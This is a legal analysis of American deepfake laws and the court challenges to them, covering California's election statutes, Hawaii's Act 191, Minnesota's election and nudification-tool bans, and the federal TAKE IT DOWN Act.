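For a similar reason, the judge struck down the audio rule, which required spoken disclosures at the beginning and end of a recording and every two minutes in between. He had spared the rule in 2024 because he considered it reasonable on its face, but it belonged to the provisions on candidates who post fakes of themselves, so by itself it would have burdened only those candidates. Removing the vague harm standard would not have saved the statute either, because the ban would then have covered every convincing fake of a candidate, including harmless ones. The ruling leaves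 open whether the state could require a modest label on all materially deceptive content, serious or comic.

### Who the rulings protect, and the appeal

Although Mendez held AB 2839 invalid on its face, his order protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert from state enforcement. He gave no reason for the limit, but two months earlier the Supreme Court had held in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. The order also binds only state officials and those acting with them. As worded, it does not stop a private recipient from suing another satirist in state court, though the defendant could cite Mendez's detailed ruling. Other federal judges have since reached similar results. One ruled in Hawaii in January 2026, and another ruled in September 2026 for a political committee accused of breaking a different election deepfake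 law, as Hansen reported in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

California did not appeal the AB 2839 decision, according to Alliance Defending Freedom. The state did file an appeal over AB 2655 on September 19, 2025 (Ninth Circuit No. 25-6138). In January 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta asked the appeals court to reinstate that law, MediaPost reported in *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The challengers filed their answers in March, and eleven briefs from outside groups supported them, according to Cahill (2026), the firm representing X Corp.

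The central issue in the Ninth Circuit appeal is whether AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers, and the court could decide it without considering any of the law's definitions. X Corp. argues only Section 230. Alliance Defending Freedom also asks the judges to uphold the result on free speech, overbreadth and vagueness grounds. It challenges the harm standard, the definition of materially deceptive content and the exception for "minor modifications". It also challenges the duty to use "state-of-the-art techniques", because Rumble knows of no tool that can identify such content. If the court reaches those arguments, it could give the first appellate ruling on California's wording. If it vacates the Section 230 judgment, the state's agreement not to enforce the law ends, and the constitutional claims that Mendez set aside would be live again. The appeal was still pending in late March 2026,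 and it is not clear whether the court has since heard argument or ruled.

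## Election deepfake laws in Hawaii and Minnesota

Hawaii and Minnesota went further than California and made it a crime to distribute election deepfakes. On January 30, 2026, federal judge Shanlyn Park in Honolulu held that Hawaii's law, Act 191, was overbroad and void for vagueness, and permanently barred state officials from enforcing it. Minnesota's law, section 609.771 of its statutes, is still enforceable after more than two years of litigation. Its challengers lost on standing and on how long they waited, so no court has upheld the law or decided whether its wording is vague or overbroad.

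### What Act 191 prohibited

Hawaii enacted Act 191 in July 2024 to stop people from recklessly distributing "materially deceptive media". The definition, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, covered an "advertisement" that depicted a person saying or doing something they did not say or do, would make a reasonable viewer or listener believe the depiction, and was created using a listed technique. The list began with generative adversarial networks (a method in which two neural networks train against each other) and similar ways of turning one image into another, then included "artificial intelligence" and ended with "digital technology".

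Distributing such an item was illegal if the person acted "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or of changing how people vote. The ban ran from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year until the general election, about nine months later.

According to The Federalist's *Judge Blocks Hawaii Law Censoring Political Satire* (2026), a first offense was a petty misdemeanor, with up to 30 days in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a second could bring a year in jail and a $2,000 fine. The higher penalty applied if the second offense came within five years of a conviction. If the distributor intended to cause violence or bodily harm, the offense became a class C felony, which in Hawaii carries up to five years in prison. The state's Campaign Spending Commission could also impose fines. The person depicted and any organization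 representing voters "likely to be deceived" could sue for damages.

Act 191 had no exception for satire, but it had a safe harbor for media with a disclaimer that met the same screen-time and letter-size requirements as California's parody label. Hawaii also required people who had edited existing material to cite the original sources. Broadcasters were exempt unless they had helped create the media. Online services were exempt for other people's posts unless they knew the content was deceptive and intended to deceive a Hawaii resident.

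### Suing before anyone was charged

The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics, sued in June 2025, before the state had charged anyone under the act. They first had to show standing, which requires plaintiffs in federal court to have suffered an injury or be about to suffer one. Plaintiffs can meet this requirement before the state enforces a law if they intend to engage in speech that the Constitution arguably protects and the law arguably forbids, and if they face a credible threat of prosecution.

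O'Brien described her intended posts in detail. She wanted to share an AI-made image of Donald Trump endorsing Governor Josh Green for reelection, and others of Green holding signs such as "Satire and parody require labels". She refused to add a disclaimer, so she posted nothing. The Babylon Bee could not yet name the candidates it would mock, but it submitted its past work on national politicians and said it would publish similar items about Hawaii politicians.

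Park rejected the state's argument that the plaintiffs' posts fell outside the definition because a reasonable viewer cannot believe self-described satire. People had mistaken The Babylon Bee's articles for real news, fact-checkers had reviewed them, and O'Brien's images would look remarkably like the governor. The state had also never promised not to prosecute. Even if it had, private organizations could still have sued, needing to show only that voters were likely to be deceived.

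### The overbreadth count

Park held that Act 191 failed strict scrutiny and then, as a precaution, compared its lawful and unlawful applications as *Moody* requires. She began with the law's scope and found three provisions that widened it.

The first was "digital technology", which the act did not define. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii accepted the plaintiffs' argument that the phrase could cover any alteration of an image, however minor. That argument seems overstated, because material had to meet all four parts of the definition. A brightened photograph of a real handshake still shows something that happened, so it would not meet the second part. But the phrase extended a law about AI to ordinary splicing, dubbing and cropping, and it made the more specific techniques on the list redundant.

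The second was the act's definition of "distribute" as conveying information "by any means", which the state had conceded included a private message to one person. Park pointed out that the recipient might not vote in the Hawaii election. The law therefore covered conversations that could have almost no effect on the electorate it was meant to protect.

The third provision was the definition of "advertisement". Hawaii's election code defines the word as any communication that identifies a candidate or ballot question "directly or by implication" and supports or opposes that candidate or question. It excludes only "sundry items such as bumper stickers". The definition covered even unpaid posts by voters, so the state could not defend the act as a regulation of commercial speech.

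Hawaii asked Park to limit "advertisement" to plain appeals to vote for or against someone. A district judge had adopted that limit in an earlier case about the same definition, but in 2015 the federal appeals court that covers Hawaii rejected a vagueness challenge to the definition, finding the wording precise enough without the limit. Park therefore declined to narrow the term, which left the deepfake law with the definition's full breadth.

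In the second step, Park treated the act's application to defamatory and fraudulent fakes as constitutional and its application to satire, parody and political commentary as unconstitutional. She concluded that the unconstitutional applications "would consistently outweigh" the constitutional ones. She did not estimate the number of cases in each group, and after *Hansen* an appeals court might have wanted a closer comparison. Her result did not depend on this comparison, however, because the act had already failed strict scrutiny.

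### Why the scienter clause made matters worse

Park based her vagueness ruling mainly on the reckless disregard clause, which left speakers and officials to predict a post's political effect. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so it protects people who were unaware of the risk. But the act did not specify how likely or how large an effect on voters had to be, and it did not require any effect to occur. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii wrote in a footnote that the clause "unconstitutionally clouds" the central prohibition instead of narrowing it.

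O'Brien's image of Trump endorsing Green shows how hard it is to predict a deepfake's effect on votes. Green is a Democrat, so the image might lose him Democratic votes, win him some Republican ones or, most likely, change nothing. O'Brien would have had to guess the effect before posting the image, as would a prosecutor before charging her.

For some speakers, though, the clause was clear but covered too much. O'Brien declared that she intended her posts to persuade people not to vote for Green, or at least disregarded the risk that they would. She could easily have recognized that she met the "changing the voting behavior" standard, because nearly all political advocacy meets it. The clause was unclear for comedians who had no electoral aim. Park did not separate overbreadth from vagueness, although a more exact description of the risk would fix only the vagueness.

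Unlike Judge Mendez in the AB 2839 case, Park considered the law neutral on its face, since under the clause a fake that won votes for a candidate could also violate it. But she expected enforcement to be one-sided in practice, because candidates do not sue over fakes that help them.

### The experts on rebuttal and education

Experts for the two sides disagreed about whether milder measures would protect Hawaii's elections as well as a ban. The state's expert described political deepfakes as "sticky" and "highly realistic" and said they can spread too quickly for a rebuttal to be effective. The plaintiffs' expert answered that deepfakes are not a special case, because written falsehoods are also convincing and memorable and spread quickly. He or she also cited studies in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced both engagement with misinformation and its spread.

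The weakest part of Park's ruling is her conclusion that targeted rebuttal appeared to be a viable alternative "despite the competing evidence". She was deciding the case on summary judgment, which resolves a lawsuit without a trial, and judges are not supposed to choose between conflicting evidence at that stage. Both sides had told her that no important facts were in dispute, but their experts disagreed about whether rebuttal works in time.

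She had better support on media literacy, because the experts mostly agreed. The plaintiffs' expert thought that teaching people about digital media and politics would probably reduce the harm more than a ban would. The state's expert accepted that people with these skills are more likely to recognize a political deepfake and less likely to believe it. Neither expert established how much a public campaign could achieve before the next election, but the state had the burden of proof.

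The state also damaged its own case by conceding that "much of what Act 191 restricts would also constitute unprotected defamation". The concession helped on overbreadth, where the state needed to show many lawful applications, but under strict scrutiny it suggested that Hawaii's defamation law already covered the same fakes. Hawaii also had a statute against knowingly publishing false information about when, where or how to vote. The state could have argued that defamation suits usually end long after an election, but it submitted no evidence that its existing laws were inadequate.

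Park ruled on a Friday, three days before the ban was due to take effect again. Her injunction bars the officials from enforcing Act 191 against anyone, whereas the order in California protects only the people who sued. Hawaii did not appeal. It settled in May 2026 and paid more than $118,000 in attorneys' fees, according to Alliance Defending Freedom's *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii* (2025), which the plaintiffs' lawyers updated after the settlement. The decision is final, but no appeals court has reviewed its reasoning and other judges do not have to follow it.

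### Minnesota's section 609.771

Minnesota passed its law in May 2023, more than a year before Hawaii, and amended it in 2024. The current version of Minnesota Statutes' *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* defines a "deep fake" as a recording, image or other technological representation "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" it shows speech or conduct that did not happen. Its production must also have depended substantially on technical means and not on a human impersonator, so an actor's impression of a governor does not count.

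| Element | Hawaii, Act 191 | Minnesota, section 609.771 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the media | A candidate or ballot question, with support or opposition | Any person shown saying or doing something false |
| Technique | AI, listed machine-learning methods or "digital technology" | Substantial dependence on technical means |
| State of mind about the fake | "Recklessly distribute" | Knowledge or reckless disregard that the item is a deep fake |
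| Connection to an election | Reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing votes | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result |
| Consent of the person shown | No exception | A violation only without consent |
| Disclaimer | Safe harbor if it meets the format rules | No safe harbor |
| Period | February of an even-numbered year to the general election | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, and from the start of absentee voting before a primary or general election |
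| Usual maximum sentence | 30 days and $1,000 | 90 days and $1,000 |

The Hawaii and Minnesota laws use nearly the same test of realism. Their most important difference is in how they connect a fake to an election. Hawaii's law required speakers to predict what voters would do, whereas Minnesota's requires them to know only what they are trying to achieve. Minnesota's law also specifies what a person must know about the item itself, which Hawaii's phrase "recklessly distribute" left unclear. The 2023 version of Minnesota's law covered people who "reasonably should know" that an item was fake, so someone who carelessly believed a video was genuine could have been guilty. Since July 2024, the state has had to prove at least recklessness.

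These features make section 609.771 less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge than Act 191, though "injure a candidate" is still vague because it could mean damage to a reputation, the loss of votes or both. The intent requirement does much less to limit the law's breadth, because influencing the result of an election is a normal and protected purpose of political speech. The law's breadth therefore depends mostly on the realism test, and a court would have to decide whether that test excludes enough satire.

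Minnesota's severe penalties make precise wording more important. A repeat offense within five years can bring five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. A candidate for state or local office who is convicted also forfeits the nomination or the office, so an incumbent could lose a seat for sharing a video. *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), from the challengers' lawyers at Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, describes the forfeiture penalty as apparently unique.

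### Kohls v. Ellison: labels and standing

Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris video at the center of the California litigation, sued Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison and a county attorney in September 2024. Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, joined him. They argued that the law violated the right to free speech and was void for vagueness. On YouTube, the video had "parody" in its title and a notice that its sound or images had been altered. Franson had reposted Musk's X post of the video, which had neither the label nor the notice.

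In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's election deepfake law on January 10, 2025. She explained that parody in constitutional law is speech that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts. The statute covers only media that a reasonable person would believe, so she concluded that it excludes parody. Kohls appeared to label all his videos, so the law did not threaten him and he had no standing.

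Franson did have standing, at least for the Harris video. Minnesota argued that the video's script was too implausible to fool a reasonable person, even without a label. But the state's own expert had testified that users often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real, and Governor Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar had treated Musk's post as realistic. Provinzino concluded that a reasonable person would not believe another image Franson had shared, which shows Governor Tim Walz waving so hard that his forearms fly off.

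On this reading, the same video can fall outside the law when Kohls posts it and arguably within it when Franson does. In a March 2026 request for reconsideration, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Rehearing en banc petition* (2026), the challengers objected that the title is not part of the video. The objection has some force as a matter of fair notice, because a creator can choose a title but cannot make other people copy it, and someone who receives only the file has to decide how a reasonable person would understand it. But viewers see posts with their titles, and it would be odd to ignore a clear label when asking what they would believe.

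The interpretation also gives satirists limited protection. Federal judges relied on it to find that Kohls had no reason to sue, but Minnesota's courts decide what the statute means and could read it differently in a prosecution. Hawaii's similar argument about satire failed, partly because The Babylon Bee, unlike Kohls, refused to label its work. Kohls's voluntary labels kept him from challenging Minnesota's law, although he and other satirists had objected in California to being forced to use labels.

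Kohls also argued that he posted some unlabeled videos, but he had given the district court no evidence of any. He said the law would also reduce his income by discouraging other people from sharing his work. But people had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times, and he could not identify anyone the law had discouraged or any money he had lost.

### Sixteen months of delay

Franson could sue, but she did not get a preliminary injunction, which is meant to prevent serious harm that cannot wait for a final judgment. She had voted for the law herself, and she waited more than 16 months after the legislature passed it to request the injunction. Provinzino considered the delay inexplicable and the harm partly self-inflicted, and noted that Kohls had challenged California's law on the day the governor signed it.

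Franson replied that the 2024 amendments had changed the law and that there had been no federal elections in 2023. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Steven Colloton (2026) rejected both arguments on February 9 for a unanimous panel of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. Minnesota had held state and local elections in 2023, and the basic ban had not changed. Colloton described the amendments as altering only the timing and the penalties. His description omits the change in the required state of mind, which Provinzino had listed, but this probably did not affect the outcome, because that change narrowed the law and so gave Franson no new reason to fear prosecution.

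Her best argument was the Supreme Court's holding that losing the freedom to speak, even briefly, is an irreparable injury. Colloton answered that the Court also expects reasonable diligence from people who seek emergency relief in free speech cases. That requirement seems right for someone who understood the law and waited, but it is harder on an ordinary user, who may not learn of the law until an election approaches.

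The plaintiffs lost more time by appealing the January 2025 ruling and agreeing to pause the case in the district court. Bloomberg Law's *Court Doubts Injunction Need in Election Deepfake Law Challenge* (2025) reports that Colloton asked at the October 2025 appeals hearing why they had not pressed on to a final judgment. Their lawyer said that they wanted guidance on the constitutional questions. The panel declined to give any because it could affirm the ruling on delay without deciding those questions.

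The Hawaii plaintiffs sued about 11 months after their state's law was enacted, as long as the wait that defeated an injunction in an earlier Minnesota free speech case. But they asked for summary judgment, where such delay matters much less, and got a final ruling within eight months of suing. In July 2026, a federal judge cited *Kohls v. Ellison* as precedent on delay when denying xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, an emergency order against Minnesota's separate ban on "nudification" tools (*xAI TRO Order*, 2026).

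A decision is still possible after the Eighth Circuit's ruling because Kohls may submit more evidence of standing, and Franson may seek a permanent injunction despite her delay. The court later denied the request for rehearing.

### X Corp. v. Ellison

X Corp. filed its own challenge in April 2025, claiming that section 609.771 violated the federal and state constitutions, was impermissibly vague and conflicted with Section 230, as reported in The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). Erin Maye Quade, the law's author, called it "clear and precise" in a statement quoted by Fortune. Judge Provinzino, who is also hearing this case, put the constitutional claims on hold until the *Kohls* appeal ended but let X pursue the Section 230 claim, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case*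 (2025).

Provinzino ruled against X at that stage on December 2, 2025, again for lack of standing. The statute applies to anyone who disseminates a deepfake intending to injure a candidate or influence an election. She found that X had not shown that it ever has such an intent, and MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her as saying that its lawyer "admitted as much at oral argument". X described itself as largely indifferent to its users' motives. It had also not shown that its own technology had ever alerted it to a deepfake, according to passages quoted in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (Goldman, 2025).

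The contrast with California arises because the two statutes regulate different parties. AB 2655 ordered platforms to remove or label posts, so X was clearly subject to it and could raise Section 230. Minnesota's law contains no such order. Its specific intent requirement narrows the offense, which also makes it hard for a platform to show that it risks prosecution. X might reasonably worry that a prosecutor would infer bad intent from a decision to leave a video up, but a court needs some evidence that this is likely.

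X has since amended its complaint. In September 2026, Ellison asked Provinzino to dismiss the new version, arguing that X still had not shown a credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. The *Kohls* case is on hold for possible coordination with X's, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute reports. Each lawsuit has been delayed by the other, and neither had produced a ruling on vagueness, overbreadth or Section 230 by late September 2026.

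### A sign of how the Eighth Circuit might rule

A different Minnesota case gives some indication of how the free speech claims might fare. On August 20, 2026, another Eighth Circuit panel considered a state ban on knowingly false statements made within 60 days of an election with intent to keep someone from voting. An advocacy group wanted to say that people still serving felony sentences outside prison cannot vote, although a state statute allows them to. Judge David Stras wrote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026) that the First Amendment protected the group's speech, even if it was wrong.

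The panel readily found standing and called the requirements "lenient". That finding may help Franson and X only a little, because the county had already filed a claim against the group, whereas nobody has taken action against Franson or Kohls under section 609.771.

The reasoning on false speech is a bigger problem for Minnesota. Stras rejected the state's comparison to fraud law because the ban did not require anyone to have relied on the falsehood, which was also one of Mendez's reasons in California. Section 609.771 does not require reliance either. Unless a particular deepfake is defamatory or falls within another historic exception, the state would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny.

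Minnesota can distinguish the cases. Stras was concerned that officials would punish one side of an arguable legal question, where fact and opinion can be hard to separate. Whether a candidate spoke the words in a recording is usually a plain question of fact. That makes a deepfake law easier to justify, but the state would still have to prove that rebuttal and other measures are inadequate.

To defend Minnesota's law, Attorney General Keith Ellison submitted declarations from two experts who concluded that free speech was not enough to counter deepfakes. One of them, Professor Jeff Hancock, had used ChatGPT to prepare his declaration and had not noticed that it contained invented citations. Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the declaration.

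## Sexual deepfakes and bans on nudification tools

Election deepfake laws failed in California and Hawaii because they restricted political speech and depended on guesses about voters. Laws on sexual images have done better in American courts. Most of them protect an identifiable person from a specific injury, and obeying them doesn't require guessing about voters. But the first federal attempt to ban computer-made sexual images failed. In 2026, Minnesota took a new approach by banning tools that make such images instead of punishing the people who share them.

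### "Appears to be" and "actual minor"

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that child pornography has no First Amendment protection, mainly because making it involves abusing a child. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban to pictures that might involve no child. The new law covered any image, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be, of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct". It also covered material promoted in a way that "conveys the impression" of showing a minor. A first offense could bring 15 years in prison.

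In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court held both the "appears to be" and "conveys the impression" provisions overbroad. The words "appears to be" covered images made without harming any child, including those of adult actors who looked young, so the reasoning in *Ferber* did not apply. Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that teenage sexuality is a theme of *Romeo and Juliet* and of acclaimed modern films, and that a single explicit scene could expose a film's owner to severe punishment whatever the film's merit. The "conveys the impression" clause could punish people for possessing a film because of how someone else had once marketed it.

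The appeals court had also found both phrases vague, but the justices did not decide that point. A viewer can judge the apparent age of a person in a picture, so "appears to be" is not especially hard to apply. The problem was mostly what the words covered, as with the "reasonable person" definition in California's AB 2839.

The government had argued that realistic fakes would let people who traded real abuse images claim the images were computer-made. Kennedy answered that the state may not ban lawful speech to catch unlawful speech. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed only with the result, left room for a narrower law if technology ever made it impossible to prove that an image was real. That possibility is much less remote now than it was in 2002.

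The plaintiffs had not challenged a neighboring clause on images altered so that an "identifiable minor" appears to be engaged in sexual conduct. Kennedy remarked that these affect real children and are closer to the images in *Ferber*. A sexual deepfake of a real person resembles these altered images more than the wholly invented ones that the Court protected. Even so, the Eighth Circuit declined to treat such an image as entirely unprotected in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), where the defendant had put a girl's face on a picture of adults having sex. The court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the conviction.

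Congress rewrote the marketing provision in 2003. It now punishes anyone who knowingly advertises, distributes or solicits material in a way that reflects a belief, or tries to make someone else believe, that the material is an obscene depiction of a minor or shows "an actual minor" in sexually explicit conduct. Michael Williams, who had advertised sexual pictures of a toddler in an internet chat room, challenged the provision, but the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2 in *United States v. Williams* (2008).

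The new provision punished the offer rather than the picture, so it did not cover later owners of a mislabeled film. It also replaced "appears to be" with "actual minor", so a person could openly offer computer-made images as such without violating it, unless the images were obscene. Liability depended on what the speaker believed or intended, not on the impression the material gave. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that offers to supply illegal material have no constitutional protection, even if the speaker is mistaken and the material is lawful. Justice David Souter objected in dissent that this would let prosecutors punish people for trading images that *Free Speech Coalition* had protected, if they believed the images showed real children.

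Williams also argued, and the appeals court had agreed, that the law was vague because a proud grandparent's email about bath-time photographs might seem to reflect a belief that they were child pornography. Scalia replied that whether a person held a belief is a true-or-false question, even if it is hard to prove, whereas whether conduct is "annoying" depends on personal taste.

### Real images shared without consent

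State laws on intimate images, often called revenge porn laws, gave courts a different problem, because the images usually show adults, are genuine and are not obscene. Three state supreme courts upheld such laws between 2018 and 2020, for different reasons.

Vermont's law was the narrowest. It applied to someone who knowingly disclosed a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person without consent, intending to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce that person, if the disclosure would cause a reasonable person to suffer harm. It exempted matters of public concern. In *State v. VanBuren* (2018), the Vermont Supreme Court declined to create a new category of unprotected speech but held that the law survived strict scrutiny. The defendant had found a woman's nude photographs in a man's Facebook account and posted them publicly. The charge was later dismissed because the state had not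 shown that the woman could reasonably expect privacy when she sent the man the photographs.

Illinois's law on sharing private sexual images required no intent to harm. It covered anyone who intentionally shared a sexual image of an identifiable adult, had obtained it in circumstances where a reasonable person would know it was meant to stay private, and knew or should have known that the person had not consented. Bethany Austin had sent relatives a letter explaining why her engagement had ended, along with nude pictures that a neighbor had sent to her fiancé. In *People v. Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the law 5–2. The majority considered it a privacy rule that depended on how a person obtained and shared an image, not on what the image expressed, and so applied a test less demanding than strict scrutiny. The dissenters thought that a law limited to sexual images was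 obviously based on content.

In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a similar law that also lacked an intent-to-harm requirement. Michael Casillas had taken a sexual video from a former girlfriend's account and sent it to others. An intermediate court had struck the law down as overbroad, partly because a careless person could violate it. The Supreme Court reversed, finding that the law satisfied strict scrutiny because it covered only intentional sharing of private images and listed exemptions.

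The Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota laws all required an identifiable person and a lack of consent, and both facts existed before the defendant shared the image. The required state of mind varied. Vermont's law required malice, which helped it survive a challenge. The Illinois and Minnesota laws survived without that requirement because they still applied only to a person who intentionally shared an image and at least had reason to know that the subject had not consented.

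These rulings apply less clearly to deepfakes. The courts compared intimate images to medical records and other private facts, but a fabricated nude reveals nothing true about the person it depicts. The better argument for restricting it is that it falsely depicts a real person's body or actions, which makes it more like defamation or impersonation. That argument is strongest when viewers mistake the image for a photograph. Labeling the image as fake can prevent that mistake but may do little to reduce the person's humiliation.

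### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, covers both genuine and fabricated images. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual that was created or altered by software, AI or other technological means and that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of that individual. "Intimate" has a fairly exact meaning, since the image must show the uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or adult female nipple, certain bodily fluids, or sexually explicit conduct.

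The TAKE IT DOWN Act's realism test excludes cartoons and crude collages, but it does not specify whether a caption counts as part of the "whole" that the reasonable person views. The same uncertainty about labels arose over the Harris video in Minnesota's election case. A separate federal bill, the DEFIANCE Act, covers a convincing forgery even if a label identifies it as fake. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such provision, so a publisher could argue that writing "AI" under a fabricated nude puts it outside the Act.

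The criminal provision covers a forgery of an adult only if the person knowingly published it online without the subject's consent, and the publication was intended to cause harm or did cause it. What the forgery shows must be neither something the subject voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting nor a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. For minors, the act replaces the harm requirement with an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse sexual desire, and the maximum is three years.

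This offense includes most of the elements that helped the state laws survive. Its weakest element is the alternative under which actual harm, including psychological harm, is enough regardless of the publisher's purpose. But the publisher must still have acted knowingly, the subject must not have consented, and the harm must be to one person, who can testify about it. Whether that person was harmed is a much more definite question than whether a video cost a candidate votes.

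The takedown provision is broader. It applies to websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and since May 19, 2026, it has required them to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request must be signed, identify the image and state a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual. This part of the act omits the criminal provision's limits on harm, public concern and voluntary exposure. A news photograph of a topless protester could therefore be lawful to publish and still draw a valid-looking request.

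The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to this mismatch before the act passed. So did the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse and supports criminal penalties. All three feared that a platform would remove almost anything someone reports, because it has 48 hours to act and faces penalties for keeping an image but is protected from liability for removing it in good faith. Unlike the similar removal system in American copyright law, the act does not require a platform to hear from the person who posted the image, and it contains no specific penalty for a false request.

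Supporters reply that the duty covers only nudity and sexual conduct, which many platforms already remove under their own rules, and that a victim cannot wait for a court order while copies spread. The act penalizes only a failure to "reasonably comply", and the Federal Trade Commission, not private litigants, enforces it. These points weaken the claim that the provision will suppress large amounts of political speech, but they don't explain why Congress left out the public-concern exception, which would have done victims little harm.

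In an overbreadth challenge, a court would probably find that most removal requests concern images Congress may restrict, so the outcome would depend on how often platforms remove lawful images. Section 230 defeated California's AB 2655 because it overrides conflicting state laws, but it is a smaller obstacle to the federal removal duty because Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes. It is unclear whether anyone has challenged the removal duty in court or whether the commission has brought a case under it.

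### Minnesota bans the tool

Both parts of the federal act apply after someone has published an image. Minnesota passed a criminal law on sharing sexual deepfakes in 2023, together with its election law. In February 2026, a state House committee heard from three women whose photographs had been turned into pornography by the same trusted acquaintance. He had used pictures of more than 80 women. One of the three, Molly Kelley, later told FOX 9 in *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law* that "the harm here is at creation" and that laws about sharing therefore do not prevent it.

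The legislature responded with House File 1606, which passed with one vote against. Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7, and it took effect on August 1. The law prohibits providers of websites, apps, programs or other services from letting people access, download or use them to "nudify" an image. Providers face civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages. The law does not penalize individual users.

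The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes the law's two-part definition of "nudify". The tool must change or create an image or video of an identifiable person to show an "intimate part" that the original did not show. The result must also be realistic enough that "a reasonable person would believe" the body part is that person's own. The law takes its list of intimate parts from the state's criminal code. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) gives the list as "the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks, or breast". The law exempts services that require a human creator to apply substantial technical or artistic skill and judgment.

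| Element | TAKE IT DOWN Act, crime for adult deepfakes | TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Minnesota, HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who publishes the image | The platform that hosts it | The provider of the tool |
| What the image shows | Specified uncovered body parts, bodily fluids or sexual conduct | The same | A listed body part, with no requirement that it be uncovered |
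| Consent of the person shown | No crime if the person consented to publication | No duty if the person consented to publication | No exception |
| State of mind | Knowing publication | None, once a valid request arrives | None |
| Matters of public concern | Excluded | No exception | No exception |

The borrowed list of intimate parts causes much of the law's breadth. Criminal codes use such lists to define sexual touching, and touching someone's inner thigh can be an assault even if the person is wearing trousers. The same words cover far more in a law about images, because a picture of an inner thigh is often just a picture of someone in shorts.

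### xAI's objections and the state's answers

xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool makes and edits pictures, sued on July 27, 2026. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists its legal theories as overbreadth and discrimination by content, with no separate claim that the law is void for vagueness. That was a sensible choice, since xAI's best examples are images that the definition seems to cover quite clearly.

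xAI points to shirtless men, people in swimwear and satire. Gizmodo describes one of its examples, an AI picture of Illinois Governor JB Pritzker and former New Jersey Governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The company also objects that the law has no exception for work with political, journalistic, artistic, medical or religious value, or for people who consent. It wants Minnesota to use the narrower definitions in the TAKE IT DOWN Act and the state's existing deepfake law. In an August 18 filing, the U.S. Justice Department argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law but took no side on whether to suspend it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*.

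The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replies to the swimwear objection that the law is about choice, not nudity. A competitive swimmer who poses in a Speedo chose to appear that way, while a fully clothed person whom a tool redraws in a Speedo did not. This explains well why the second image can be degrading, especially for a child. But it confirms that the law covers pictures without nudity, and it does not explain the law's treatment of a satirist's image of a politician in a wrestling outfit.

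The state gives two answers about satire that are hard to reconcile. The first is that the realism requirement excludes all parody, because a reasonable person does not take parody as fact. Judge Provinzino read Minnesota's election law that way when she found that Christopher Kohls lacked standing. The second is that a satirist may make a shirtless "strongman" picture of a politician with a program such as Photoshop, but not with an automatic tool. If the law already excluded parody, the satirist would not need to change programs. The realism test also depends only on whether viewers would believe that the body part belongs to the person. Someone might know that two governors never wrestled and still believe that a picture of them wrestling shows their real chests.

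The office suggests in a footnote that the federal court should ask the Minnesota Supreme Court to interpret "intimate part" if its meaning is unclear. The state court could limit the term to exposed or sexualized depictions, which would exclude many of xAI's examples from the term. Until it does, providers have to plan around the term as written.

Minnesota accepts that the law covers a consenting adult's image but argues that the burden is slight because the adult can take a nude photograph instead. It relies on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court upheld restrictions on breaking digital locks. The challengers gave the example of a teacher who needed to extract clips from a DVD for class, and the court answered that the teacher could use the fast-forward button. The comparison is reasonable for a couple exchanging pictures but weaker for a film studio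 that has an actor's permission to create a nude scene digitally so that the actor does not have to undress.

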